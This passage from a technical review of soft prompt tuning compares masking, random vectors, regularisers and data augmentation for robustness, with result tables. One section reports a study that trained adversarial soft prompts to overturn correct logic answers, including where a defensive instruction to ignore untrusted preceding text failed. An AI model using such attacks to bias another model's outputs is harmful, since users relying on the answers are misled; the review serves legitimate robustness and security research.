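The gains may be somewhat optimistic, because Fan and colleagues set the thresholds after studying many examples from these datasets. The method also needs a complete first answer before it can decide anything, which adds computation. Their comparisons don't include the simpler remedy of dropping the whole soft prompt whenever an answer looks suspect. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, masking raised Llama3-8B from 13.2% to 14.8%. Both scores are below what guessing would give, so something else was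 wrong that masking didn't fix.

### Trained vectors against random ones

Masking treats the soft prompt as useful learned content with a few harmful parts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Noise to Diversity*, tested whether the learned content matters at all. They compared three optimised methods for mathematical reasoning with vectors that nobody had trained, drawn at random to match the average and spread of the numbers in the model's embedding table. The optimised methods were:

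- TTSV, which trains 20 vectors to make the model less uncertain as it writes its answer
- SoftCoT, in which a small assistant model produces new vectors for each question and a trained network converts them for the main model
- LTPO, which adjusts 8 vectors afresh for each question to raise the model's confidence

Only TTSV trains a fixed prompt in the usual sense. Kim and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and AIME24 (the 30 problems of a 2024 American school competition). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five draws for the random vectors and three runs for each trained method.

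| Soft prompt | MATH-500, 1.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | AIME24, 1.5B | MATH-500, 7B | GSM8K, 7B | AIME24, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 85.3 | 10.0 | 83.2 | 95.5 | 13.3 |
| Random | 74.1 | 85.0 | 13.3 | 83.5 | 95.6 | 16.7 |
| TTSV | 72.3 | 84.1 | 6.7 | 83.6 | 95.0 | 15.6 |
| LTPO | 74.1 | 84.7 | 7.8 | 82.9 | 94.9 | 13.3 |
| SoftCoT | 72.9 | 84.8 | 8.9 | 83.7 | 94.6 | 17.8 |

On GSM8K, the trained methods scored 0.4 to 1.2 points below the model with no soft prompt at both model sizes. They also scored lower on AIME24 in the smaller model, but the largest deficit was a single problem, worth 3.3 points. In the larger model, SoftCoT had the best AIME24 score.

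Kim and colleagues then replaced the trained vectors with random ones. On MATH-500 with the smaller model, this raised TTSV's accuracy from 72.3% to 75.1% and SoftCoT's from 72.9% to 73.7%, while LTPO's fell from 74.1% to 73.8%. With the larger model, TTSV and SoftCoT each lost a little over a point and LTPO didn't change. Shuffling the numbers inside each trained vector made no consistent difference either. They conclude that most of the gain in these settings comes from inserting vectors, whatever their values.

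However, the contents of the vectors do affect the model's answers. When Kim and colleagues trained TTSV with a learning rate 1,000 times higher, GSM8K accuracy in the smaller model dropped from 84.1% to 2.6%, and the same change cut SoftCoT's accuracy to 36.0%. Badly trained vectors can therefore make almost every answer wrong, even though well-trained ones may do little better than noise.

Random vectors can also lower accuracy, depending on the format of the input. In a single run, adding them to the end of a plain-text question lowered a 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.2% to 54.1%. When the question was in a chat template, which the model had not been trained to use, adding them raised accuracy from 58.3% to 76.0%. A soft prompt that improves a model's score may therefore encode nothing about the task, so random vectors are a useful fourth baseline alongside full fine-tuning, a hard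 prompt and no prompt.

Kim and colleagues had the smaller model attempt each of the 30 AIME24 problems 16 times, with new random vectors for each attempt. It solved 11 problems at least once, including all 6 that it had solved without the vectors. One of the new successes was a problem about the smallest sphere that can hold any box of a given surface area and volume. The model solved it once in 16 attempts with random vectors and never without them. This suggests that the benefit comes from more varied attempts, not from reliable improvement on any one question.

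This variety arises early in the answer, and attention helps to explain why. If a token attends to L random vectors and n text tokens, the vectors' share of its attention is at most

L / (L + n × e^Δ)

where Δ is the lowest score of any text token minus the highest score of any random vector. With 20 vectors and Δ equal to 0, the share is at most 17% after 100 tokens of text and 3% after 600. The bound shrinks this way only if Δ stays the same as the text grows. Trained vectors whose scores rise in later steps could keep their influence, which would fit the pattern that Fan and colleagues found in wrong answers.

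### Collapse on harder problems

Kim and colleagues also note that several optimised methods get worse on hard, unfamiliar tasks, but they take this claim from *Thinking on the Fly* by Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), who developed LTPO. Ye and colleagues tested a version of SoftCoT trained on GSM8K with four general-purpose models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy across the four models, in per cent. The filler tokens are untrained placeholders added to the question.

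| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 81.7 | 58.7 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Filler tokens | 83.8 | 58.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| SoftCoT | 82.7 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LTPO | 84.6 | 60.5 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

SoftCoT raised accuracy by a point on GSM8K, its training dataset, but lowered it by about 5 points on MATH-500 and to zero on AIME. AIME has 30 problems a year, and four models made 240 attempts. They got 16 right without a soft prompt and none with SoftCoT, a difference too consistent to be chance. Ye and colleagues think the likely cause is that the network trained on GSM8K doesn't suit competition mathematics.

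This collapse does not always happen. In Kim and colleagues' tests, SoftCoT was also trained on GSM8K but still solved some AIME24 problems, perhaps because the underlying models specialised in mathematics. Those tests also cast doubt on LTPO as the remedy. At both model sizes, LTPO did no better on AIME24 than the model with no soft prompt, although Ye and colleagues had found a clear advantage with most of their models.

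### A preference for one answer

Soft prompts can also push a model towards one answer regardless of the question. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) trained soft prompts to do this, to find out how easily they can overturn correct answers. The questions were syllogisms, each with two premises and a conclusion. In one task the model judged whether the conclusion follows from the premises (validity), and in the other whether all three statements can be true together (satisfiability).

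Chen used 256 logical forms, each worded in four ways, for example with ordinary nouns or random strings of letters. Only 24 forms have the rarer answer, which is "valid" in one task and "unsatisfiable" in the other. Chen trained soft prompts of 8 or 16 vectors to make the model replace the rarer answer with the common one. One term of the loss rewarded the wrong answer on the targeted examples, and another rewarded the correct answer on every training example.

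The table gives the percentage of targeted answers that changed from right to wrong. All the test forms were absent from training.

| Model | Trained change | Familiar wording | New wording | Rephrased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 85.4 | 90.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Valid to invalid | 89.6 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 93.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
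| Qwen3-8B | Valid to invalid | 81.2 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 40.9 | 39.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Valid to invalid | 60.9 | 56.2 | 54.4 |

The effect therefore persisted with new logical forms, new vocabulary and new instructions. Each test set had only six targeted forms, so the exact figures are uncertain. When Chen divided the forms differently, the rate for Gemma's valid arguments rose from 61% to between 91% and 99%. But across four such divisions with the two larger models, trained vectors beat random ones in all 16 comparisons, by 37 to 99 points.

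The vectors had mostly learned to favour one answer rather than a rule of logic. Chen varied which letter stood for which answer, so the vectors could not have been favouring a letter. Adding a constant of 2 to the score of the favoured answer, with no soft prompt, changed 75% to 78% of the targeted answers in Qwen3.6. The training loss allowed this shortcut because a model that always answers "invalid" gets every invalid argument right. A soft prompt trained in good faith on data where most examples have the same label could learn the same bias.

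A soft prompt trained to bias answers on one task can cause errors on another, even when the bias itself barely transfers. Chen trained soft prompts to make Gemma call invalid arguments valid, then used them on satisfiability questions. The prompts changed only 0.3% of answers in the corresponding direction, but made 42.1% of the correct "satisfiable" answers wrong. Soft prompts that store a document can also cause errors by introducing its content into unrelated answers.

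Ordinary text had no comparable effect. Chen searched a collection of neutral phrases for ones that changed Qwen3.6's answers. With one of them, "island compass mark. silver ribbon knot. calm compass needle.", in front, the model called the argument "all Q are P, all R are Q, therefore some P are R" invalid. The argument is valid under Chen's assumption that every group has at least one member. The selected phrases changed the model's answers on up to 12.5% of the examples used to choose them and on none of the test examples.

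Chen does not explain this difference, but it probably comes from how the phrases were found. The best phrase in a list can come out on top by luck on a couple of examples, whereas gradient descent adjusts the soft prompt's vectors to change the answers to many examples at once. The best 20 of 1,000 random soft prompts, chosen in the same way as the phrases, also did poorly, changing 2% of targeted test answers in one task and 14% in the other. The phrases were neutral by design, so the search did not test sentences that openly tell the model to answer "invalid".

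### Ignored instructions and unusable answers

As a defence, Chen's prompts included a statement that any text before the instruction was untrusted and that the model must ignore it. The soft prompt came before the instruction, so the model failed to follow this order whenever the vectors changed its answer. The vectors enter the attention calculation even when the prompt includes such a statement, so the statement can at best weaken their effect.

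Soft prompts also changed the answers that the models generated. Chen chose the most effective soft prompts using separate development data, then tested them on new syllogisms. They changed 97% to 100% of Qwen3.6's targeted answers and 93% to 94% of Gemma's on satisfiability. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 67% and 81%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results don't show whether working through the syllogism would have prevented these changes.

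Copying activations from a run without the soft prompt into a run with it gave some idea of where the change occurs. Replacing the activations for the syllogism's words in a late layer had almost no effect on the answer scores. Replacing them for the entire text, including the instructions, undid 74% to 82% of the change. Chen cautions that this result does not identify a particular reasoning mechanism, but it suggests that the disturbance extends well beyond the premises and conclusion.

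With the selected soft prompts, 4.5% of Qwen3-8B's outputs on satisfiability matched neither permitted label. In the development tests without a soft prompt, every output could be read as one of the labels. The two results come from different sets of syllogisms, so the soft prompt may not be the only cause of the difference.

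## Trials of regularisation and perturbation during prompt training

Many different soft prompts can fit the same training examples, and the ordinary loss does not favour those that also work on other data. Regularisation is meant to favour them, usually by adding a weighted penalty to the loss.

Regularisation can penalise answers that change when noise is added to the input, attention that shifts away from the prompt, or representations that differ from those of a hand-written prompt.

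Most of these methods date from 2022 to 2024, and their developers tested them on models that are now several generations old. The scores are out of date, but newer work has added few tests on out-of-distribution data.

### Noise in the input

Chen, Huang and Cheng (2023) began *PTP* with the observation that prompt training is unstable. They applied P-tuning v2, which trains vectors at every layer much as prefix tuning does, to RoBERTa-large, an older Meta language model that fills in masked words. On three SuperGLUE tasks, the variance in accuracy across five runs with different random seeds was 8 to 12 times that of full fine-tuning. When they plotted the loss against small shifts in the input embeddings, they found sharp peaks, so a tiny change in the input could raise the loss steeply.

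PTP trains the prompt on noisy copies of the inputs to flatten these peaks. Each step updates the prompt on a batch of examples, alters the inputs while keeping their labels, and updates the prompt again on the altered batch. Chen and colleagues tried four kinds of alteration:

- random noise added to a few of the input embeddings
- a mask token in place of some of the words
- adversarial noise, which the program finds by repeatedly nudging the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss most, within a fixed limit
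- adversarial word swaps, which replace words with similar ones that are harder for the model

Adversarial noise gave the largest gain, beating plain P-tuning v2 by an average of 1.94 points with BERT-large and 1.63 points with RoBERTa-large across the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Random noise and masking gained between 1.3 and 1.7 points, and word swaps gained at most 0.5. All four methods reduced the variation between runs, but strong noise on many embeddings could leave the prompt worse than one trained without noise.

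In another test, with 32 training examples per task, adversarial noise raised scores by 2.34 points. Those runs also updated the language model's own weights, so they provide little evidence about soft prompts for a frozen model.

PTP made training more reliable and slightly more accurate. But all of these tests used data from the same source as the training data, so they don't measure whether PTP made prompts more robust to a new domain. A review of kitchen equipment differs from a film review by far more than a little noise, and in particular ways that random noise does not imitate.

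### Noise that imitates the new domain

Guo, Li and Yu (2022), in *Improving the Sample Efficiency of Prompt Tuning with Domain Adaptation*, had already tried to aim the noise at a particular domain. Their method, OPTIMA, needs labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled examples from the target domain. It repeats three steps:

1. For each source example x, the program searches for a small change δ to the embeddings that alters the model's answer as much as possible.
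2. The search also favours changes that make x look like a target example. A small classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell the two domains apart, and δ scores higher the more it fools the discriminator.
3. The prompt is then updated to answer x correctly and to give nearly the same answer to x + δ.

Written out, with f(x) for the model's answer probabilities, the search and the prompt's loss are:

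δ* = the δ of length at most ε that maximises KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) − log Pr(source | x + δ)

prompt loss = −log Pr(correct answer | x) + KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ*))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In an invented example, the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9. If δ lowers this to 0.88, the divergence is only 0.002, but if δ lowers it to 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 and training changes the prompt to prevent the swing. This keeps the boundary between "yes" and "no" smooth, mainly in the region where the two domains overlap.

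Guo and colleagues tested OPTIMA on T5-large, with 100 trained vectors alongside a hand-written prompt. One task was paraphrase detection, using the MRPC news sentences and the QQP question pairs from Quora. The other was natural language inference, or judging whether one sentence follows from another, using MNLI, SNLI, SICK and CB. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the target data, before the prompt was trained on any target labels. Plain transfer means an ordinary soft prompt trained on the source data, and untargeted noise means OPTIMA without the discriminator.

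| Source → target | Hand-written prompt only | Plain transfer | Untargeted noise | OPTIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC → QQP | 45.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 68.9 |
| QQP → MRPC | 33.8 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 71.2 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 35.9 | 79.2 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| MNLI → SICK | 37.1 | 51.8 | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| MNLI → CB | 55.4 | 63.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 41.7 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| SNLI → SICK | 37.1 | 52.7 | 51.8 | 53.8 |
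| SNLI → CB | 55.4 | 47.6 | 45.8 | 49.4 |

OPTIMA beat plain transfer on every pair, by 3.9 points on average. Untargeted noise improved accuracy by 1.5 points, so more than half of OPTIMA's improvement depended on having text from the target domain. OPTIMA also raised accuracy on the source data by 0.3 to 3.2 points.

The hand-written prompt was a weak baseline on most of these tasks. On MRPC, its 33.8% is about what a model would get by answering "no" to nearly every pair. Yet on CB, in the last row, it beat every soft prompt that Guo and colleagues tried, including OPTIMA. CB has only 56 test examples, so the 6-point gap amounts to about three questions. The likely cause is that, by word overlap, the "neutral" examples in SNLI resemble the "yes" examples in CB more than CB's own neutral ones. Keeping answers steady under small changes does not help when similar text has a different label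 in the new domain.

An older technique trains the prompt to hide which domain a text comes from, whereas OPTIMA uses noise to do this. The older technique did worse than OPTIMA on seven of the eight pairs, but on MNLI → SICK it reached 61.9% against OPTIMA's 55.2%. Guo and colleagues suspect that a soft prompt has too few parameters to both solve the task and hide the domain.

Each prompt was then trained further on eight labelled target examples per class. On MRPC, the OPTIMA prompt reached 71.2%, while full fine-tuning on the same examples reached 59.5%. The comparison favours OPTIMA because its prompt had first been trained on more than 360,000 labelled Quora pairs that the fine-tuned model was not trained on.

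### Steady attention on the prompt

Collecting text from the target domain is impossible when nobody knows what the next domain will be. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Concentrate Attention*, looked for a property of a prompt that predicts its OOD accuracy in advance. They measured how much attention the answer position pays to the prompt in the deep layers of RoBERTa-large:

concentration(x) = sum of the attention weights on all prompt tokens, for input x

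strength = average concentration over all inputs

fluctuation = standard deviation of concentration over all inputs

Suppose the concentrations for three reviews are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The strength is 0.7 and the fluctuation is 0.08. Concentrations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same strength but a fluctuation of 0.28, because the third review draws attention away from the prompt.

Li and colleagues compared a handful of soft and text prompts for sentiment classification, obtained from one set of reviews and tested on another. Accuracy fell by 8.5% on average, with drops ranging from 2.6% to 18.6%. The prompts that held up best tended to have high strength and low fluctuation, but with so few prompts this pattern is only suggestive.

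Their loss turns the pattern into two penalties. One is simply 1 − strength. The other is a contrastive loss, which pulls together examples with the same label and pushes apart examples with different labels. For each example the program lists how much attention each prompt token receives, then compares the lists. If an example's list has similarity s₁ to a list with the same label and s₂ to one with a different label, the loss is

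−log [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) ]

where τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.18, and equal similarities give 0.69. This term steadies attention among examples that share a label, which is not quite the overall fluctuation that Li and colleagues had measured.

They tested the penalties on three sentiment datasets and three inference datasets. For each task, they trained on a few examples from two of the datasets and tested on the third. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six test sets.

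| Method | OOD, no penalty | OOD, strength only | OOD, steadiness only | OOD, both | ID, no penalty | ID, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 56.0 | 56.4 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 62.7 | 62.3 |
| Prefix tuning | 62.8 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 64.6 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| P-tuning v2 | 63.4 | 62.8 | 63.7 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 |

Using both penalties raised the three methods' scores by 1.47, 1.78 and 1.02 points, with almost no loss of in-distribution accuracy. Using either penalty alone sometimes hurt performance. The strength penalty lowered P-tuning v2's average and cut its accuracy on QNLI, an inference dataset, from 52.8% to 50.9%.

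The averages include the inference half of the test, where the soft prompts scored between 41% and 54%. That is close to guessing, because each of those datasets has two possible answers. On the sentiment half alone, the combined penalties raised scores by about 2.1 points for prompt tuning and prefix tuning and 1.2 for P-tuning v2.

The choice of baseline affects the results far more than the penalties do. Plain hand-written prompts averaged 50.6% on the same OOD tests, well below every soft prompt. Prompts with solved examples reached 68.5%, and text prompts that a reinforcement-learning program picked for each input reached 72.6%. Applying the attention idea to that program raised its score to 73.9%, compared with 64.6% for the best soft prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that text guides the model more precisely, while a soft prompt may overfit its source domains.

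The strength penalty rewards a soft prompt for drawing attention, which seems to conflict with two earlier results. In the invented attention example, a prefix that took 91% of the attention left an unfamiliar input with almost no influence, and Fan and colleagues found that wrong mathematical answers depended more on the soft prompt in their later steps. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since RoBERTa produces one word. RoBERTa also reads text in both directions, so the positions of an input-layer prompt can absorb information about the review before the answer position attends to them. Vectors at the start cannot do this in a model that reads only from left to right.

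The method nevertheless helped three such models, all 7-billion-parameter descendants of Meta's Llama. On multiple-choice questions from unfamiliar datasets, prefix tuning gained 1.6 to 2.1 points. With Llama-2, the penalised prefix reached 69.2%, compared with 68.7% for solved examples without any penalty. Li and colleagues state that the method cannot be applied directly to open-ended generation.

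### Extra training signals

Two other methods try to give the prompt better information during training. The simpler one is the soft prompt construction (SPC) loss, which Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPC*, designed for moving between domains. They treat the prompt as a bridge from input to output and argue that the ideal prompt would combine the information in both. The loss therefore penalises the squared distance between the prompt's embeddings and a mixture of the input's and output's embeddings:

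SPC loss = ‖ W [W_x e_x ; W_y e_y] − W_p e_p ‖²

Here e_x, e_y and e_p are the embeddings of the input, output and prompt, and the W's are matrices learned during training and then discarded. One prompt has to serve every input, so the penalty pulls it towards something like an average of the training pairs. The formula itself doesn't stop the matrices from shrinking to zero, which would remove the penalty without improving the prompt.

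Zhao and colleagues trained on a source domain and then on a single batch of 16 labelled target examples. The table gives F1 scores for paraphrase detection, which are lowered both by missed paraphrases and by pairs wrongly labelled as paraphrases.

| Source → target | Model | Prompt tuning | With SPC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP → MRPC | T5-small | 68.5 | 79.3 |
| QQP → MRPC | T5-XL | 70.5 | 77.8 |
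| MRPC → QQP | T5-small | 53.1 | 63.6 |
| MRPC → QQP | T5-XL | 54.0 | 60.9 |

Gains of 7 to 11 points are large, and ID scores also rose, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. However, about two-thirds of MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "same" would get an F1 of about 80 there. The improved MRPC scores are no higher than that, and F1 alone cannot show whether the prompt learned to recognise paraphrases or to answer "same" more often.

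The results for summarisation were less favourable. Zhao and colleagues trained prompts for BART, an older Meta model, on BBC articles about one subject and tested them on four others. Prompt tuning with the SPC loss beat prefix tuning on 14 of the 20 pairs of subjects by ROUGE-L, usually by about a point. It did worse on all four pairs where the training articles were about technology. The test did not include prompt tuning without the SPC loss, so it does not show how much the loss contributed.

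StablePT changes the structure of the model as well as the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *StablePT*, wanted training to depend less on the prompt's starting values. In their tests, ten runs of ordinary prompt tuning on one set of film reviews differed by up to 17 points in accuracy. They suspected that a badly chosen soft prompt adds noise to the text when both enter the model together, so they separated the two:

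1. The hand-written prompt and the input go through the frozen model, followed by one new trainable layer. This layer's output at the masked word gives the answer.
2. The soft prompt goes into a second trainable layer, which uses it to query the output of the first.
3. A contrastive loss on the second layer's output groups examples by label, and its gradient also adjusts the first layer.

On eight classification datasets with a few training examples each, using the small RoBERTa-base model, StablePT averaged 72.6% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for prompt tuning and 69.8% for full fine-tuning. The standard deviation between runs was about 3.2 points for prompt tuning and 0.7 for StablePT. Separating the soft prompt from the input helped most. When Liu and colleagues attached the two again, accuracy on four of the datasets fell by 4.4 points on average, compared with 1.5 points when they dropped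 the contrastive loss.

StablePT barely counts as a soft prompt method in the usual sense. The answer comes from the first new layer, so the soft prompt affects the answer only by shaping that layer during training. A fair comparison would be with another method that trains a similar number of weights.

The main trial also used in-distribution data. The closest it came to changing the input was comparing six wordings of the hand-written prompt. Across these wordings, StablePT's accuracy on film reviews ranged from 81.5% to 84.8%, while a method that joins hard and soft prompts in one input ranged from 68.6% to 77.6%. The wordings were used to set up training, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a user rewords the prompt after training.

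### Staying close to a hand-written prompt

Researchers working with CLIP had a clearer target, because they knew that CoOp's learned vectors did worse than hand-written prompts on unseen classes. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2023) compared the two kinds of prompt on 11 datasets. The further CoOp's class embeddings had moved from those of the hand-written prompt, the more accuracy it lost on unseen classes. The largest loss, about 21%, was on a dataset of textures, where the embeddings had also moved furthest.

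Their method, KgCoOp, penalises this distance:

loss = classification loss + λ × average over the trained classes of ‖w_i − w_i^hand‖²

Here w_i is the text encoder's output for class i with the learned vectors, w_i^hand is its output for "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and λ, the penalty weight, is 8. Khashabi and colleagues had penalised the distance between the prompt vectors and word embeddings. KgCoOp lets the vectors take any values as long as the frozen encoder turns them into nearly the same class description as the handwritten prompt. This is a more sensible constraint, because a vector's nearest word is a poor guide to its effect.

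The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 11 datasets, with 16 training images per class. CoOp did better on unseen classes here than in the original comparison, where it reached 63.2%.

| Prompt | Trained classes | Unseen classes | Training time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 69.3 | 74.2 | – |
| CoOp | 82.6 | 68.0 | 6 ms |
| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 | 160 ms |
| KgCoOp | 80.7 | 73.6 | 6 ms |

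KgCoOp's penalty recovered 5.6 of the 6.2 points that CoOp had lost on unseen classes, but lowered accuracy on trained classes by 1.9 points. It added no measurable training time. KgCoOp still scored slightly below the hand-written prompt on unseen classes, as one would expect, since the penalty pulls the learned prompt towards the hand-written one.

*Self-regulating Prompts* (Khattak, Wasim and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptSRC, a method for CLIP that constrains more of the model. It trains prompt vectors at the layers of both the image encoder and the text encoder. The loss penalises the difference between image features with and without the prompt, the same difference for text features, and the KL divergence between the prompted and unprompted predictions. The reference text features are averaged over many hand-written templates, so the prompt does not depend on the wording of any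 one of them.

Khattak and colleagues also found that ordinary prompts keep improving on trained classes while getting worse on unseen ones. Stopping training early would protect the unseen classes but reduce accuracy on the trained ones. PromptSRC instead averages the prompts from different points in training. Its weights follow a bell curve, so early prompts, which have learned too little, and late ones, which are too specialised, count for less.

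The measure of success was the harmonic mean of accuracy on trained and unseen classes. On average over the 11 datasets, PromptSRC scored 8.26 points above hand-written prompts and 1.42 above MaPLe, the best earlier method. Most of the lead over hand-written prompts could come from the trained classes, where learned prompts have a large advantage, so that lead doesn't measure robustness alone.

The penalties in KgCoOp and PromptSRC, like the ordinary loss, are computed only on the training classes and images. They can still help with unseen classes because all classes share the same prompt vectors. A change to those vectors that barely moves the text embeddings of 50 training classes is less likely to distort the embedding of an unseen class.

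### Regularisers for newer language models

The same idea could be applied to a language model by requiring its answers with a soft prompt to stay close to its answers with a written instruction. Recent work on language models has mostly regularised other things. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method called PGSPT that projects soft prompts onto the space of word embeddings to make them readable. The experiments on nearest words give little reason to expect that this alone would make the prompts robust.

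Huang and colleagues' own method, TSLoss, treats the prompt vectors as a cloud of points and adds two penalties to the usual loss. One is the variance of each vector's distance to its nearest neighbours, which discourages isolated vectors and tight clumps. The other applies to pairs that are very close together or very far apart. The researchers chose these penalties after finding that prompts with a compact, evenly connected structure tended to give more accurate answers.

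The tests covered five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, all released by early 2024, on school mathematics, general knowledge and questions about long documents. The average gains over an ordinary soft prompt, across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, were as follows.

| Method | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalty on the size of the vectors (L2) | 0.5 |
| Penalty on the distances between vectors | 2.2 |
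| Dynamic Prompt Corruption (masking) | 4.7 |
| TSLoss | 5.2 |

The L2 penalty, the most common regulariser in machine learning, had almost no effect here. It limits a vector's length but not its direction. TSLoss scored only half a point higher than Dynamic Prompt Corruption, the masking method of Fan and colleagues. Each prompt was trained on 10 examples and tested on 100 questions per dataset, so a single question changes the score of one run by a full point.

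The training and test questions came from the same dataset to keep the comparison controlled, so TSLoss has no out-of-distribution result. Huang and colleagues also report that TSLoss needs fewer steps to fit its training examples perfectly, for instance 62 instead of 118 with the smallest model on mathematics. Faster fitting is convenient, but poor robustness does not come from difficulty fitting the training data.

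The 2026 work that does test regularisation on shifted data concerns text prompts. In further checks on TextReg, Fu and colleagues replaced the stronger model used in optimisation with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting prompts kept between 91% and 102% of the earlier accuracy on the puzzles. The researchers also restarted from two longer, more detailed prompts, in case a short starting prompt had favoured a method that keeps prompts short. TextReg still had the highest average in seven of eight comparisons. Some of the soft prompt trials include similar checks. When Zhao and colleagues trained prefixes to rewrite questions, the SPC loss cut the ROUGE-L gap between random and word-embedding starting values from 2.0 to 0.4 points. Huang and colleagues found that TSLoss sped up training at penalty weights of 0.1 to 1 but prevented convergence at a weight of 10.

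### How the gains compare

The next table compares each method with the same kind of soft prompt trained without it. It leaves out StablePT because StablePT trains extra layers, and PromptSRC because its published gains are over other methods.

| Method | Model | Average OOD gain (points) | Average ID change (points) | Data used from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | BERT-large | Not tested | +1.9 | None |
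| OPTIMA | T5-large | +3.9 | +1.6 | Unlabelled text |
| Attention penalties on prompt tuning | RoBERTa-large | +1.5 | −0.4 | None |
| SPC loss, paraphrase F1 | T5-XL | +7.1 | +0.8 | 16 labelled examples |
| KgCoOp, unseen classes | CLIP | +5.6 | −1.9 | None |
| TSLoss | Five models | Not tested | +5.2 | None |

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but the larger OOD gains have identifiable causes. OPTIMA and the SPC loss both used data from the new domain, and KgCoOp improved on a learned prompt that had performed well below a hand-written phrase. The attention penalties had neither advantage and gained 1 to 2 points. OPTIMA's untargeted noise, which also used no target data, gained 1.5 points.

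A gain of that size is smaller than the gap between prompting methods. In the attention trial, prefix tuning rose from 62.8% to 64.6% on unfamiliar data, while prompting with ordinary solved examples scored 68.5%. Someone who expects unfamiliar inputs would do better to try solved examples first, at least with models of that type.

Almost all the evidence comes from classification, where the model picks one of a few labels. Zhao and colleagues scored summaries and rewritten questions by their overlap with a reference text, and Huang and colleagues checked the answers to mathematics problems, but only on familiar data. None of the trials counted the questions that the model could answer without a regularised prompt but got wrong with it, and none tested the model on off-context queries with the prompt still loaded. A penalty that keeps attention on the prompt could make the model worse at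 those queries even while improving its results on a new set of film reviews.

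## Trials of prompt and data augmentation

Unlike regularisation, which changes the loss, augmentation changes the training examples. Prompt tuning computes its loss only on training inputs, so an obvious way to make a soft prompt behave well on other inputs is to train it on more kinds of input.

A training input has two parts that can vary. One is the task input x, such as a film review. The other is the template t, which is the instruction and any other text around the task input, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" The soft prompt P goes in front of both. Input augmentation replaces x with altered copies a(x) and keeps the label y, and instruction augmentation keeps x and draws t from a set of wordings. With both at once, the training goal becomes

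maximise over P: the average, over examples, alterations and wordings, of log Pr(y | [P; t(a(x))])

Altering the input is riskier than rewording the instruction, which rarely changes the right answer. Deleting "not" from "not worth seeing" reverses the meaning, so the altered copy has the wrong label.

The term "prompt augmentation" causes some confusion because it has more than one meaning. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025), which is about labelling the columns of data tables, uses it for training with several templates. Some surveys use it for adding solved examples to a prompt, which involves no training. The sentence frames that made soft prompts easier for a model to describe were a form of instruction augmentation, and the embedding noise that Guo and colleagues used was a form of input augmentation.

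### Altered copies of the training texts

Obadinma, Guo and Zhu (2023), in *Effectiveness of Data Augmentation for Parameter Efficient Tuning with Limited Data*, tested three standard kinds of input augmentation on datasets of 250 to 2,500 training examples:

- **EDA** (easy data augmentation) replaces words with synonyms, and inserts, swaps and deletes words at random. Each operation affected 5% of the words, and each sentence produced 8 or 16 altered copies.
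- **Back-translation** translates a sentence into French, Spanish, German or Chinese and back again.
- **Mixup** blends two examples. It mixes the model's final vectors for two sentences in a random ratio and mixes their labels in the same ratio, so a blend of 70% of a positive review and 30% of a negative one has the target "70% positive".

The trials used BERT-base, with 110 million weights, and RoBERTa-large, with 355 million. The table gives the average change in accuracy across four datasets, in points, compared with the same training method without augmentation. It leaves out a fifth dataset, a test of pronoun meaning that the models hardly learned.

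| Model | Training method | EDA | Mixup | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | P-tuning v2 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| BERT-base | LoRA | −3.8 | −3.3 | −2.4 |
| BERT-base | Full fine-tuning | −1.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | P-tuning v2 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | LoRA | −2.3 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | Full fine-tuning | −2.7 | −1.1 | −2.3 |

Only back-translation with P-tuning v2 on BERT clearly helped, raising accuracy on CB from 90.6% to 94.8%. With RoBERTa, every kind of augmentation lowered average accuracy for every training method. RoBERTa, the larger model, had less room to improve, since P-tuning v2 already averaged 92.7% on it without augmentation, compared with 80.4% on BERT. Differences of a point or two on single datasets mean little because some validation sets have 100 examples or fewer.

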